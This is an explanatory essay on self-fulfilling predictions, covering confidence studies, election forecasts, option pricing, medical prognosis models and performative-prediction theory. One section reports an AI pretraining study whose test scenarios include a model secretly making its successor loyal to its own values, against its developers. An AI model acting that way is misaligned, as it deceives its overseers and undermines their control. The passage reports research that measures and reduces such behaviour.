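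After the feedback, the people who got the encouraging forecast expected to score 66% on average, and the others expected 44%. But their actual scores were 43% and 39%, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers described the experiment to another group, who could win prizes by guessing the scores correctly, and they guessed 61% and 47%. To check whether they had just overestimated how much the feedback changed people's expectations, the researchers told a third group what the test-takers had actually expected. This group's guesses were still 14 points apart.

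Guessing ages may be something that trying harder doesn't improve, so Tenney and colleagues repeated the experiment with mathematics problems. The results were much the same:

| Test | Gap in expected scores | Gap in actual scores | Gap that observers predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing ages | 22 points | 3.3 points | 14 points |
| Mathematics, online | 22 points | 1.3 points | 12 points |
| Mathematics, in person | 14 points | 0.4 points | 29 points |

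In another online mathematics test, the optimists scored 38% and the pessimists 45%. The pessimists were probably slightly better at mathematics to begin with, since the difference was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for practice scores.

Optimism may still have some effect. The age-guessing data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 9, but even a gain of 9 would be well short of what the observers predicted.

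Optimism did change how long people kept trying. In another experiment, people searched for Waldo, a small figure hidden in crowded drawings, and could give up on any picture. They were told at random that they were good or bad at this. Those told they were good spent 15.0 minutes on twelve pictures, and those told they were bad spent 12.4. The optimists found 5.6 Waldos on average and the pessimists 5.3, a difference that was not statistically significant. In an earlier study by Thérèse Bouffard-Bouchard, which Tenney and colleagues describe, students who got flattering feedback about a word task attempted more problems but didn't solve more of them correctly.

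The participants in these experiments learned what to expect a few minutes before the test, whereas Merton's student neglected his studies over weeks. If confidence works mainly by keeping people studying, a test given right after the feedback will not capture most of the effect of confidence. So these experiments are better evidence about the effect of an athlete's confidence at the start of a race than during a winter of training.

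### The lucky golf ball

In 2010 Lysann Damisch and two colleagues in Cologne reported striking evidence that confidence can improve performance. Students who were told "So far it has turned out to be a lucky ball" holed 65% of ten short golf putts, while those who heard only that everyone had used the ball holed 48%. The students' expectation of putting well might have made itself true, even though the belief that the ball was lucky stayed false. In related experiments, the researchers found that lucky charms increased people's confidence in their own ability.

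The golf experiment had only 28 students, and the true effect could have been anything from almost nothing to very large. Calin-Jageman and Caldwell (2014), in *Replication of the Superstition and Performance Study*, repeated it with 124 American students, after registering their plan and getting advice from Damisch. They moved the target further away because their students found the original distance too easy. The students with the "lucky" ball said they felt luckier, but they did only 2% better than the others, compared with 35% in the original experiment in Cologne.

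The researchers wondered whether their message had been too weak, so they ran a second experiment. Students drew a ball from a bag, and those who got one with a green clover on it heard "Wow! You get to use the lucky ball". They did 2.5% better than the others, which was again well within chance. Pooling both experiments gave an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.21 to 0.30. If scores vary about as much as they did in Cologne, even the top of that range would mean only about 6 extra putts in a hundred, compared with 17 in the original study. Some difference between the Cologne and American studies could explain the conflict, but a chance result in a very small sample is a simpler explanation. In *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)*, Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues also found little or no effect when they retested a claim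 that feeling powerful improves putting.

### Predicting what one will do

Expectations may affect whether people do something more than how well they do it. In a study published in 1980, the psychologist Steven Sherman asked people whether they would agree to spend three hours collecting money for a cancer charity. About 48% predicted that they would. When the charity later made the request, 31% of the people who had made a prediction agreed, compared with 4% of those who had not been asked for one.

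This is called the self-prophecy effect. Eric Spangenberg and Anthony Greenwald reviewed the early experiments on it in 1999. Later estimates are smaller than Sherman's. In 2016, Chantelle Wood and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 116 tests and found an average effect of 0.24 standard deviations, which would raise a 50% chance of doing something to about 60%.

Sherman's experiment compared people who made a prediction with people who made none. Finding the slope of someone's response map requires comparing one prediction with another, so the experiment doesn't reveal it. Someone who says she will volunteer may also be forming an intention, and the intention, rather than the forecast, could be what changes her behaviour.

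### How flat is the map?

Tenney and colleagues' age-guessing experiment does allow a rough estimate of a slope. A gap of 22 points in expectations went with a gap of 3.3 points in scores, so each extra point of expectation added about 0.15 points. If p is the score that people expect, as a fraction of the questions, the straight line through the two groups' averages is

f(p) = 0.33 + 0.15p.

On this line, an expectation of 0.33/0.85, or about 39%, would come true. Both groups expected more than that. The optimists were 23 points too high and the pessimists 5, so the optimists' extra confidence mostly added to their error. In the online mathematics test, the slope was only 0.06.

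If the slope is below 1 everywhere, f(p) − p falls as p rises and can cross zero only once, so there is only one self-consistent belief. A small slope also keeps that belief close to what ability alone would predict. Suppose a student has a 60% chance of passing if he goes into the exam expecting 50%. His self-consistent credence is about 62% if the slope is 0.15, but 75% if it is 0.6, like the anxious student's. If his credence is 20 points above the self-consistent one, a slope of 0.15 raises his chance of passing by only 3 points, so after a few exams he should notice that he is overconfident.

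Even people who overrate optimism don't seem to think it raises results point for point. The observers who knew what the test-takers expected thought that 22 points of optimism would add about 14 points to the score, a slope of 0.64. That is well below the slope of 1 in philosophers' examples of a leap whose chance of success equals the jumper's credence.

But these slopes are averages over many people, so a few people could have steep maps even if the average slope is small. Suppose that nine pupils in ten have flat maps, while the tenth gives up if his credence is below 50%, so that his chance of passing is 20% below that point and 80% at or above it. Raising everyone's credence from 44% to 66% would then raise the average pass rate by only 6 points, a slope of about 0.27, which the age-guessing data can't rule out. Yet the tenth pupil would have two self-consistent beliefs, since a credence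 of either 20% or 80% would match his chance of passing.

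## Do published forecasts and descriptions change what they describe?

Confidence and teachers' expectations usually have small effects on one person's results. A published forecast could have larger effects, because a whole electorate may see it or a hospital may use it to decide who gets treatment. These effects are also harder to study by experiment.

### Election forecasts and turnout

Before the 2016 US presidential election, many forecasters put Hillary Clinton's chance of winning above 90%. She lost, and later said she didn't know how anyone could calculate how many people had thought her victory was "in the bag".

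Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, argued that forecasts like these discourage people from voting. They start from a standard model in which someone votes if

P × B + D > C.

P is her perceived chance of casting the deciding vote, B is what she gains if her candidate wins, D is the satisfaction of doing her civic duty, and C is the burden of voting, such as an hour off work. If a forecast convinces her that the result is settled, P falls to almost zero. She then votes only if her sense of duty outweighs the burden.

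A probability of winning can make a race look more settled than a vote share does. Gelman (2020), in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout*, gives the example of a candidate polling at 52% with a standard error of 2 points. Newspapers used to call this a statistical dead heat, but it corresponds to an 84% chance of winning. Westwood and colleagues note that the real error in polls is often about twice the sampling error that pollsters report, and with a standard error of 4 points the same candidate's chance falls to 69%.

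In a survey experiment with 4,151 Americans, Westwood and colleagues showed some people a candidate's probability of winning and others an expected vote share with a margin of error. Those who saw the probability were more certain that the leading candidate would win. About one person in ten mistook the probability for a vote share, reading an 85% chance of winning as 85% of the votes.

The survey found no significant effect on whether people said they would vote. The evidence that forecasts reduce voting comes from a second experiment, a game that simulated elections and made voting costly. Participants voted less as the forecast probability moved away from 50%, while forecasts of vote share had no similar detectable effect. The researchers defend the game by pointing out that 93% of survey respondents said they would vote, which left almost no room for a forecast to make a difference. That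 is a fair reply, but a game leaves out the friends, campaigns and habits that get people to vote in real elections.

Evidence from real elections is less specific to forecasts. Turnout fell by 12 percentage points in French overseas territories that voted after the release of exit polls, but an exit poll gives voters much more information about the result than a forecast does. In American surveys from 1952 to 2016, people who expected one candidate to "win by quite a bit" were about 2.5% less likely to vote, although people who care less about politics may also pay less attention to how close a race is. Field experiments avoid that problem, but their results are mixed. Telephone calls about polls that showed a close race raised turnout among the people they reached. Postcards with a similar message had no detectable effect, including in the experiment in *One in a Million* (Gerber, Hoffman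 and colleagues, 2017). Some voters may have thrown the postcards away unread.

Nate Silver, the founder of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, sharply criticized the paper. He said that people in the experiment were underconfident when they saw probabilities, which contradicted the paper's main idea. The political scientist Matt Grossmann suggested that both sides could be right. Someone who sees a 75% forecast may lower it to 65% in their own mind and still picture a landslide, while someone who sees an eight-point lead may think the race is nearly even. Gelman found no evidence in the paper for Silver's claim.

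Oleg Urminsky and Lucy Shen had run similar experiments. In one of them, people who saw Clinton's chance of winning guessed that she would get 60.5% of the vote, when the forecast was 52.6%. But across four studies with 854 people, they found no significant difference in voting intentions. Urminsky also pointed out that the misperception is smallest in close races, where a few missing voters matter most. The misperception is larger in a lopsided race, but many people would have to stay at home to change the winner.

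Lower turnout makes a forecast self-defeating only if the leader loses more voters than her opponent. Gelman imagines that people who follow forecasts become 5% less likely to vote, and that two thirds of them are Democrats. Suppose also that 30 of every 100 voters follow forecasts. Then 1.5 of the 100 stay at home, and a Democrat who led by 52 votes to 48 now leads by 51 to 47.5. If the standard error is still 2 points, her chance of winning falls from 84% to about 81%, which is what the forecaster should publish. This correction is much smaller than the one for underestimated polling error, but the effect still takes half a point off her lead, and in 2016 the margins in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin were each less than a point.

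A reader of Gelman's post worried that several forecasts could all be valid once people react to them. That can't happen if forecasts only make the leader's supporters complacent, because a higher forecast for the leader then lowers the leader's actual result, and only one forecast can match the result it produces. Several forecasts could be valid only if there were a strong bandwagon effect.

Gelman concluded that he didn't know whether forecasts could swing an election. *Response to FiveThirtyEight's Podcast about our paper, "Projecting confidence"* makes a similar concession about 2016. Forecasts probably change how close a race looks, but their effect on actual turnout remains uncertain.

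### Prices on prediction markets

On election night in 2018, FiveThirtyEight's live model handled partial vote counts badly and briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House of Representatives. Westwood and colleagues report that the Republicans' price on PredictIt, a betting market, then rose above 50%, and that yields on US government bonds rose by a few hundredths of a percentage point. Because the forecast was a mistake, it provides a rough natural experiment. Traders seem to have followed it, though they could have misread the partial counts themselves.

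Prices on betting markets are forecasts too. A price of 80 cents for a contract that pays $1 if a candidate wins implies that she has roughly an 80% chance. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, argues that such a price can affect events because everyone can see it and knows that everyone else can see it. For example, many donors may privately doubt that a candidate can win but keep giving because they don't know that others share their doubts. A falling price shows them all that others have lost confidence too. If they stop giving, journalists report that the campaign is in trouble, and the candidate's actual chances get worse.

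The same price can make the favourite less likely to win if her supporters become complacent or her opponents work harder. Nechepurenko expects prices to have most influence when they are public and trusted, when a price change lasts, and when no other source, such as a poll, contradicts them. Nechepurenko also expects donors, party officials and journalists to react more than ordinary voters. These conditions help predict whether people will react, but not whether their reaction will make the forecast more or less accurate.

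The paper proposes an index for identifying influential price changes, calculated by multiplying three quantities. The first compares price movements over 30 minutes with those over 5 minutes, which shows whether changes build up or reverse. The second is higher when most trading goes in one direction, and the third is higher when many traders take part and no small group dominates. After Joe Biden's debate with Donald Trump in June 2024, the price of a Trump victory on the prediction market Polymarket rose by 11 cents, but four hours later it was only 2 cents above its starting point. After the attempt on Trump's life in July, it again rose by about 11 cents and stayed there. The index is about 0.15 for the debate and 0.68 for the assassination attempt.

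These values are rough estimates, because Nechepurenko had no direct figures for how concentrated the trading was. Nobody has measured how high the index must be before people change their behaviour. Nechepurenko also uses the wrong contract's price when applying the index to Biden's withdrawal from the race. The market's probability that Biden would withdraw rose from about 19% before the debate to about 50% the next day. Nechepurenko treats this as a weak signal because the price change after the debate mostly reversed, but the price that reversed was for a Trump victory.

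The slope of the response map matters here, but the sequence of events can't reveal it, because the donors who abandoned Biden had watched the same debate as the traders. Nechepurenko accepts this and calls the size of the effect an open question. Nechepurenko's strongest evidence comes from finance, where the market-implied chance of a cut in US interest rates in June 2024 fell from about 50% to 19.4% in one day after bad inflation figures. Traders certainly used that number, which shows that a published probability affects other prices, but not whether it affects the central bank's decision, which is what the probability is about.

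### Did a formula create the prices it predicted?

Economic theories also predict prices, and traders can use a theory to decide what to buy. Biggs points out that this gives economics an unusual way to make its own predictions come true, since anyone who believes them has a financial reason to act on them.

The most famous case is a formula for pricing options. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price on or before a certain date. In 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what such an option should cost, and Robert C. Merton, the son of the sociologist who wrote about the bank run, developed the theory further. The formula uses the share's current price, the fixed price, the time remaining, the interest rate and the share's volatility, which measures how much its price moves.

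Anyone can look up the first four inputs, but volatility has to be estimated. Economists therefore test the formula by using an option's market price to calculate the volatility it implies. Suppose a share costs $100, the interest rate is zero, and an option to buy at $100 has three months left. The formula gives a price of about $4 if volatility is 20% a year and about $6 if it is 30%. If the option sells for $6, its price implies a volatility of 30%. An option to buy the same share at $90 by the same date should also imply 30%, because the share has only one volatility.

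The Chicago Board Options Exchange also opened in 1973. According to a 2003 history of the exchange by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo, early prices often differed greatly from the formula's but came close to them by the late 1970s. Black sold sheets of calculated prices, which traders carried onto the floor. They bought options priced below the sheet's figures and sold those priced above them, which pushed prices towards the formula's. The theory also helped make options respectable by presenting them as tools for managing risk, when many people had thought of them as gambling.

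The close fit ended with the stock-market crash of October 1987. Since then, options that protect against a large fall in share prices have cost more than the formula predicts if volatility is the same for every option. MacKenzie suggested that use of the theory had helped to make it less accurate. Many large investors had adopted portfolio insurance, a technique based on option theory that required them to sell as the market fell, and their selling may have deepened the crash. How much it contributed is disputed, because share prices also collapsed in countries where few investors used the technique.

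A simpler explanation for the earlier convergence is that the formula was roughly right. Its derivation shows how to imitate an option by continually trading the share and borrowing money. If an option costs more than this imitation, a trader can sell the option, buy the imitation and keep the difference. That opportunity exists whether or not other people believe the formula, and it became easier to exploit as trading got cheaper.

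Older prices give this explanation some support. In 2006 Lyndon Moore and Steve Juh concluded from option-like contracts traded in Johannesburg between 1909 and 1922 that investors understood what determined the contracts' value long before the theory existed. In 2009 Scott Mixon found that nineteenth-century option prices followed much the same pattern as modern prices. But modern prices were much closer to the levels that models predict, so the formula may well have made pricing more exact.

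To show that belief in the formula created the prices, one would need reason to think that prices would have moved towards a different formula's values if traders had used that one instead. A badly wrong formula would have lost its users money, because better-informed traders could have taken the other side of their trades. It is more plausible that prices would have converged on the formula's values anyway and that Black's sheets sped this up.

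This rival explanation doesn't apply to Charles Ponzi's investment scheme of 1920, because his claims could not have been right. He told investors in Boston that he could return 50% in 45 days by trading international postal coupons, but he did not try to do so. Instead, he used money from later investors to pay the first ones what he had promised. As Biggs recounts, seventeen people had invested by January, the sums invested then quadrupled every month, and about twenty thousand people invested in July. The belief in high returns came true for a while because it attracted new money, but the scheme then collapsed.

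Biggs also describes an experiment in which Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts let people download songs from a website that showed how often others had downloaded each one. Partway through, they reversed the figures, so that the most popular song appeared to be the least popular. The falsely promoted songs gained downloads and the falsely demoted ones lost them, but over time the very best songs climbed back up.

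### When a prognosis decides the treatment

A doctor's prediction can change a patient's condition through what the patient expects. Researchers measure this placebo effect by giving people an inert substance and comparing them with people who get nothing. In ordinary clinical trials, where patients know that they may be getting a placebo, the placebo reduces pain by about 0.27 standard deviations. In experiments where researchers tell people that the placebo is an effective painkiller, the reduction is 0.85, according to the reviews that Biggs cites. These figures are based mostly on people's own reports of their pain.

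A prognosis can also affect a patient who never hears it, by determining which treatment she gets. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer. Because radiotherapy has side effects, the hospital decides to keep it for the patients likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours have worse prospects, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients it helped.

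Some invented numbers show what happens to the model's accuracy. Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 70% of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. The other half have fast-growing tumours, and 40% of them survive six months with radiotherapy and 20% without it. The model learns from the old records, so it predicts a 70% chance of survival for the first group and 40% for the second. The hospital treats only patients whose predicted chance is above 50%.

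| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Survival with slow-growing tumours | 70% | 70% |
| Survival with fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% |
| Survival overall | 55% | 45% |
| AUC of the model (higher is better) | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Average Brier loss (lower is better) | 0.225 | 0.205 |

AUC, the most common measure of how well a medical model distinguishes between patients, is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher predicted survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. It rises because the two groups' results are now further apart, so the model is more accurate by this measure even though ten more patients in every hundred die within six months.

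The Brier loss improves too, although the prediction of 40% for fast-growing tumours is now 20 points too high. An outcome with a 20% chance is less uncertain than one with a 40% chance, which lowers the loss by more than the wrong prediction raises it. A calibration check would reveal the error, but van Amsterdam and colleagues note that medical researchers check calibration much less often than AUC. The check also only helps if somebody asks why the prediction is wrong. If the hospital simply updated the model with the new records, patients would continue to die, but the model would predict 20% and the error would disappear.

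With a small change to the example, either of two different prognoses for the same patients could be correct. Suppose the hospital gives radiotherapy to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is above 30%. If the model predicts 40% for patients with fast-growing tumours, they get radiotherapy and 40% survive. If it predicts 20%, they don't get radiotherapy and 20% survive. Both predictions are self-consistent, and the second has the lower Brier loss.

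In their simplest setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a rise in AUC can mean either harm or benefit. The hospital used to treat everybody or nobody, the model divides patients into two groups, and the new rule treats only one of them. So only one group's treatment changes, and a rise in AUC means that the two groups' results have moved apart. Whether this is good depends on which group changed:

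| Treatment before | Who gets treatment now | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Patients with a good prognosis | Harm | Benefit |
| No one | Patients with a good prognosis | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

The last row includes the case where a model's warnings help prevent what it predicts, as its makers hoped. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that warns of a dangerous fall in blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and drugs, which prevent the fall. Anyone who then compares the predictions with the outcomes will think the model exaggerates the risk, and the hospital might abandon it even though its warnings helped patients.

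Good calibration doesn't show that a model improves treatment either. In the same setting, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then it has either left treatment unchanged or changed it only for patients to whom treatment makes no difference. Such a model may still help a family prepare for the outcome.

These results come from proofs and simulated data, so they show that accurate models can do harm, but not how often. The problem appeared in the simulations even without extreme treatment effects, and some doctors withhold treatment because of a poor prognosis. For small-cell lung cancer, they use prognostic scores meant to spare patients aggressive treatment that is unlikely to help. Whether those scores harm anyone depends on what the withheld treatment would have done, which can't be learned from the outcomes of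 untreated patients.

The same gap in the evidence is most serious in intensive care. In *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, Mertens (2024) describes Chris, an imaginary patient in a coma. Tests of his brain activity predict a poor outcome, so his doctors withdraw life support and he dies. Mertens calls the prediction *transformative* if Chris would have recovered with more treatment, because it changed the outcome, and *operative* if he would have died anyway, because it changed only how and when he died.

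The two cases look identical in the hospital's records. Suppose doctors withdraw life support from a hundred patients with the same test result, and all of them die. The test will appear to be 100% accurate even if twenty of them could have recovered. Doctors can normally learn from a wrong prediction, but here withdrawing life support removes the evidence that the prediction was wrong. Mertens therefore thinks that even operative prophecies are a problem. Each one adds to the test's apparent record of success, which makes doctors more willing to act on the next prediction.

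Balcarcel and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which this affects a whole group of patients. A hospital offers ECMO, a machine that does the work of the lungs, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. Its model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get the machine and they die. When the hospital retrains the model on these deaths, the prediction falls to 0%. ECMO may meanwhile have improved enough to save some of these patients, but the hospital can't find out because it doesn't use the machine on them.

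The most direct remedy is a trial that randomly assigns some hospitals or medical teams to use the model and others to work without it. Researchers then compare how many patients survive, so the result doesn't depend on whether the predictions looked accurate. Such trials are slow and expensive, and a model may be out of date by the time one finishes.

### What AI systems learn from text about AI

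Large language models learn by predicting the next word in collections of text. That text now includes a great deal about AI, from science fiction to technical papers warning that AI systems may deceive people or resist being shut down. A model trained on it might learn to associate AI systems with such behavior and then behave that way when someone addresses it as an AI assistant, which would help make the warnings true.

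Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training models from scratch with different text about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and learned from about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model got ordinary web text. The researchers removed most discussion of AI from a second model's text, and material about sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000. A third model got the ordinary text with about 1% artificial documents added in which AI systems misbehave, and a fourth got the same amount about AI systems that behave well.

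The researchers then gave the models 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its own successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. The second choice counts as misaligned, meaning contrary to what the developers intend. For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers had generated thousands of training documents about similar situations. They wrote none for the other 1,503, to see whether any effect would carry over. The models chose the misaligned action at these rates:

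| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 45% to 9% is the largest effect, but it isn't the best evidence that existing discussion of AI is self-fulfilling. For each matching question, the model was trained on an average of about 2,800 documents in which an AI system faced a similar choice, took the right action and explained why it had rejected the other. This is closer to teaching by example than to forecasting. The fall from 40% to 6% on the other questions shows that the model learned more than a set of answers, though these questions concerned the same general kinds of danger.

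Removing existing text about AI is a more direct test of whether people's warnings have an effect, and it lowered the rates by 14 and 18 percentage points. But the model trained without discussion of AI also had less information about the situations in the test, which could have changed its answers for other reasons. Adding more text about bad behaviour raised the rate by only 6 points on the matching questions and not at all on the others, perhaps because the ordinary text already contained enough bad examples.

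After this first stage, known as pretraining, and before release, companies put models through post-training, which uses example conversations and comparisons between better and worse answers to make them helpful and safe. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training and then told them to be helpful, harmless and honest. On the matching questions, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose training text included descriptions of well-behaved AI.

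The model trained on extra text about bad behaviour did not fit the pattern, since after post-training it chose misaligned actions less often than the model trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that a model which has seen more bad behaviour may represent it more clearly, making it easier for post-training to remove. Other versions, which got the bad examples later in training, remained worse after post-training. So the effect of a gloomy description seems to depend on when the model is trained on it and what training follows.

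When the researchers added the good examples only in the last 1% of training, the rate after post-training was 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when they added them throughout. A developer could therefore try the method on an existing model without retraining it from scratch. The method lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

Choosing between two written options is a weak test of what a model would do if it could use tools and act over many steps. The models in this study were too limited to do that, and were far behind the leading ones. Their post-training was also simpler than what leading companies use, and its safety examples mostly concerned harmful requests from users rather than deception or power-seeking by the model. The researchers had the resources for only one training run for each mixture of text, so they couldn't measure how much the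 results vary by chance. In their tests, the good examples also didn't protect a model from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general.

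## What happens when a model is retrained on data it has changed?

The hospital that withdrew radiotherapy could have made its model look right again by refitting it to the new records. Organisations routinely refit their models. When a bank's predictions no longer match how borrowers behave, it usually retrains its model on recent loans. But the old model influenced whether those loans were repaid. If it rated an applicant as risky, the bank charged her more interest, which made her more likely to default. The retrained model will affect the next batch of loans in the same way.

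*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2020) introduced a mathematical framework for this process, and most later work uses its terms. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also wrote the later survey that recounts Morgenstern's argument.

### From one forecast to a whole dataset

The response map f turns one announced probability into one chance. A real model has many parameters, written together as θ, and it can change people's features as well as their outcomes. Borrowers who learn that a bank counts open credit lines against them may close some. Perdomo and colleagues therefore use a *distribution map*, D. For each model θ, D(θ) is the distribution of records the bank would see after deploying that model, where each record z contains a person's features and outcome.

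The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly model θ does on record z. The Brier loss is one example. The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss on the records that it produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

The model appears twice in this formula because it makes the predictions and also affects the records used to judge them. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower average loss on the records this one produces.

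The bank can test a model for stability by judging every rival model on the records it already has, but to test for optimality, it has to judge each rival on the records that rival would have produced. In their survey of the field, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out that this makes optimality much harder to check.

Perdomo and colleagues call retraining *repeated risk minimization*. The bank deploys a model, collects the resulting records, and finds the model with the lowest average loss on them. It then deploys that model and repeats the process. A model is stable if retraining leaves it unchanged.

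### Retraining a single score

Suppose a music website publishes the same score t for each of many similar new songs, as its estimate of their chance of becoming hits. Listeners try songs with high scores, so the chance that a song becomes a hit is

f(t) = 0.3 + 0.5t.

With the Brier loss, the score that best fits a set of records is the share of songs that became hits. If the site starts by publishing 0, 30% of the songs become hits, so it retrains and publishes 0.3. Now 45% become hits, so it publishes 0.45. The next scores are 0.525 and 0.5625, and the distance to 0.6 halves with each retraining. At 0.6 the score is right and retraining changes nothing. The Brier loss there is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24.

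To find the optimal score, the site needs the expected loss for every t, counting the effect of t on the songs. This is

f(t)(1 − t)² + (1 − f(t))t² = t² − 2t·f(t) + f(t).

Substituting 0.3 + 0.5t for f(t) gives t² − 0.6t − t² + 0.3 + 0.5t, or 0.3 − 0.1t. The loss falls as the score rises, so the optimal score is 1. When the site publishes 1, 80% of the songs become hits and the loss is 0.2. The optimal model is overconfident by 20 percentage points, but it has a lower loss than the model that is exactly right.

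This can happen because, as with the hospital's model, the Brier loss is the sum of the score's squared error, (t − f(t))², and the outcome's uncertainty, f(t)(1 − f(t)).

| Published score | Songs that become hits | Squared error | Uncertainty | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 70% | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

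Raising the score from 0.6 to 1 adds 0.04 of error but removes 0.08 of uncertainty.

Retraining moves the site away from this optimum. Each new score fits the old records better but has a higher loss once the site publishes it. Suppose the site publishes a score of 1 and 80% of the songs become hits. On those records, a score of 0.8 would have had a loss of 0.16, compared with 0.20 for the score of 1, so retraining looks like an improvement. But once the site publishes 0.8, only 70% become hits and the loss is 0.22. It then retrains to 0.7, and the loss rises to 0.23.

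### Why retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges under conditions on three quantities.

The *sensitivity* ε limits how much the data can change when the model changes. If two models are a distance d apart, the distributions of records they produce differ by at most εd, measured by the earth mover's distance. If you picture each distribution as a pile of earth, this distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, counting both how much earth you move and how far.

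The *smoothness* β limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the records change. The *strong convexity* γ sets a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upward as the parameters move away from their best values.

According to the theorem, retraining two models that are a distance d apart gives two models at most (εβ/γ)d apart. If ε is less than γ/β, that factor is below 1, so there is exactly one stable model, and repeated retraining approaches it from any starting point.

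The proof uses the fact that retraining minimizes the average loss, so the slope of that loss is zero at the retrained model. If the deployed model had been different by d, the records would have differed by at most εd, so the slope at the old minimum would be at most βεd instead of zero. Because the loss curves upward at a rate of at least γ, the new minimum can be at most βεd/γ away from the old one.

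For the music website, raising the score by 0.1 turns another 5% of songs into hits, so ε is 0.5. The slope of the Brier loss with respect to the score is 2(t − y), which changes by 2 when y changes from 0 to 1, so β is 2. The slope also rises by 2 when t rises by 1, so γ is 2. The factor εβ/γ is therefore 0.5, which is why the distance to 0.6 halved in every round.

Perdomo and colleagues showed that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions is missing. Without strong convexity, this can happen even when people hardly react to the model. Suppose a model has one parameter θ between −1 and 1, the outcome is y = 0.01θ, and the loss is yθ. For a fixed outcome, the loss is a straight line in θ, so its lowest point is at one end. If the first model is θ = 0.5, the outcome is slightly positive and retraining gives −1. The outcome is then slightly negative, retraining gives 1,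 and the model keeps alternating between the two. Smoothness is needed because otherwise a small change in the records could abruptly change the slope of the loss and move the best model a long way.

Perdomo and colleagues also limited how far apart stable and optimal models can be. The distance is at most

2Lε/γ,

where L is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in a record. If people don't react, ε is zero and the two models coincide. For the music website, changing a miss into a hit changes the loss by at most 1, so L is 1 and the limit is 0.5. The actual distance, from 0.6 to 1, is 0.4. The theorem is correct here but not very informative, since scores can only run from 0 to 1 anyway.

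### When retraining goes round in circles

Now suppose a navigation app publishes the chance t that a road will be jammed, and drivers respond by avoiding the road so reliably that the actual chance of a jam is 1 − t. If the app publishes 0, everyone takes the road and it jams. The app retrains on that result and publishes 1, so everyone stays away and the road is clear. It then publishes 0 again. The Brier loss is 1 every time, the worst possible. If the app starts at 0.3, it alternates between 0.3 and 0.7.

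A forecast of 0.5 would be correct and would also minimize the loss, 3t² − 3t + 1. But retraining never reaches 0.5 unless it starts there. The theorem doesn't apply because the sensitivity is 1, which is equal to γ/β.

The app can break this cycle by training on all its past records instead of only the latest ones. After one jammed day and one clear day, the average is 0.5. Publishing that forecast makes the chance of a jam 50%, so the average should stay near 0.5.

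No single forecast is stable for the school that gave tutors to pupils with a predicted failure rate of at least 50%, because 90% of pupils fail without a tutor and 10% fail with one. If the school retrains on only the latest records, its forecast alternates between 90% and 10%. If it starts with a forecast of 0% and retrains on all past records, its first eight forecasts are 0%, 90%, 50%, 37%, 50%, 42%, 50% and 44%. They approach 50%, but at 50% every pupil gets a tutor and only 10% fail.

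In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) proved that the school can still reach a kind of stability by choosing at random among all the models it has used. The mixture is stable if no single model has a lower average loss on the records the mixture produces. Their theorem doesn't restrict how people react. Reactions can jump, as with Perdomo's calibrated forecasts, but the theorem also covers models that change people's features, and many kinds of loss.

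The theorem applies to any *no-regret* algorithm. Regret is the algorithm's total loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight, and for a no-regret algorithm it grows more slowly than the number of rounds. This holds even if an opponent sees each model before choosing the data, so, as in Perdomo's proof, it also holds when the public reacts to the model. After T rounds, a random choice among the T models is stable to within the regret divided by T. For a single score and the Brier loss, training on all past records keeps this quantity to at most (ln T + 1)/T, which is about 0.056 after 100 rounds and 0.008 after 1,000.

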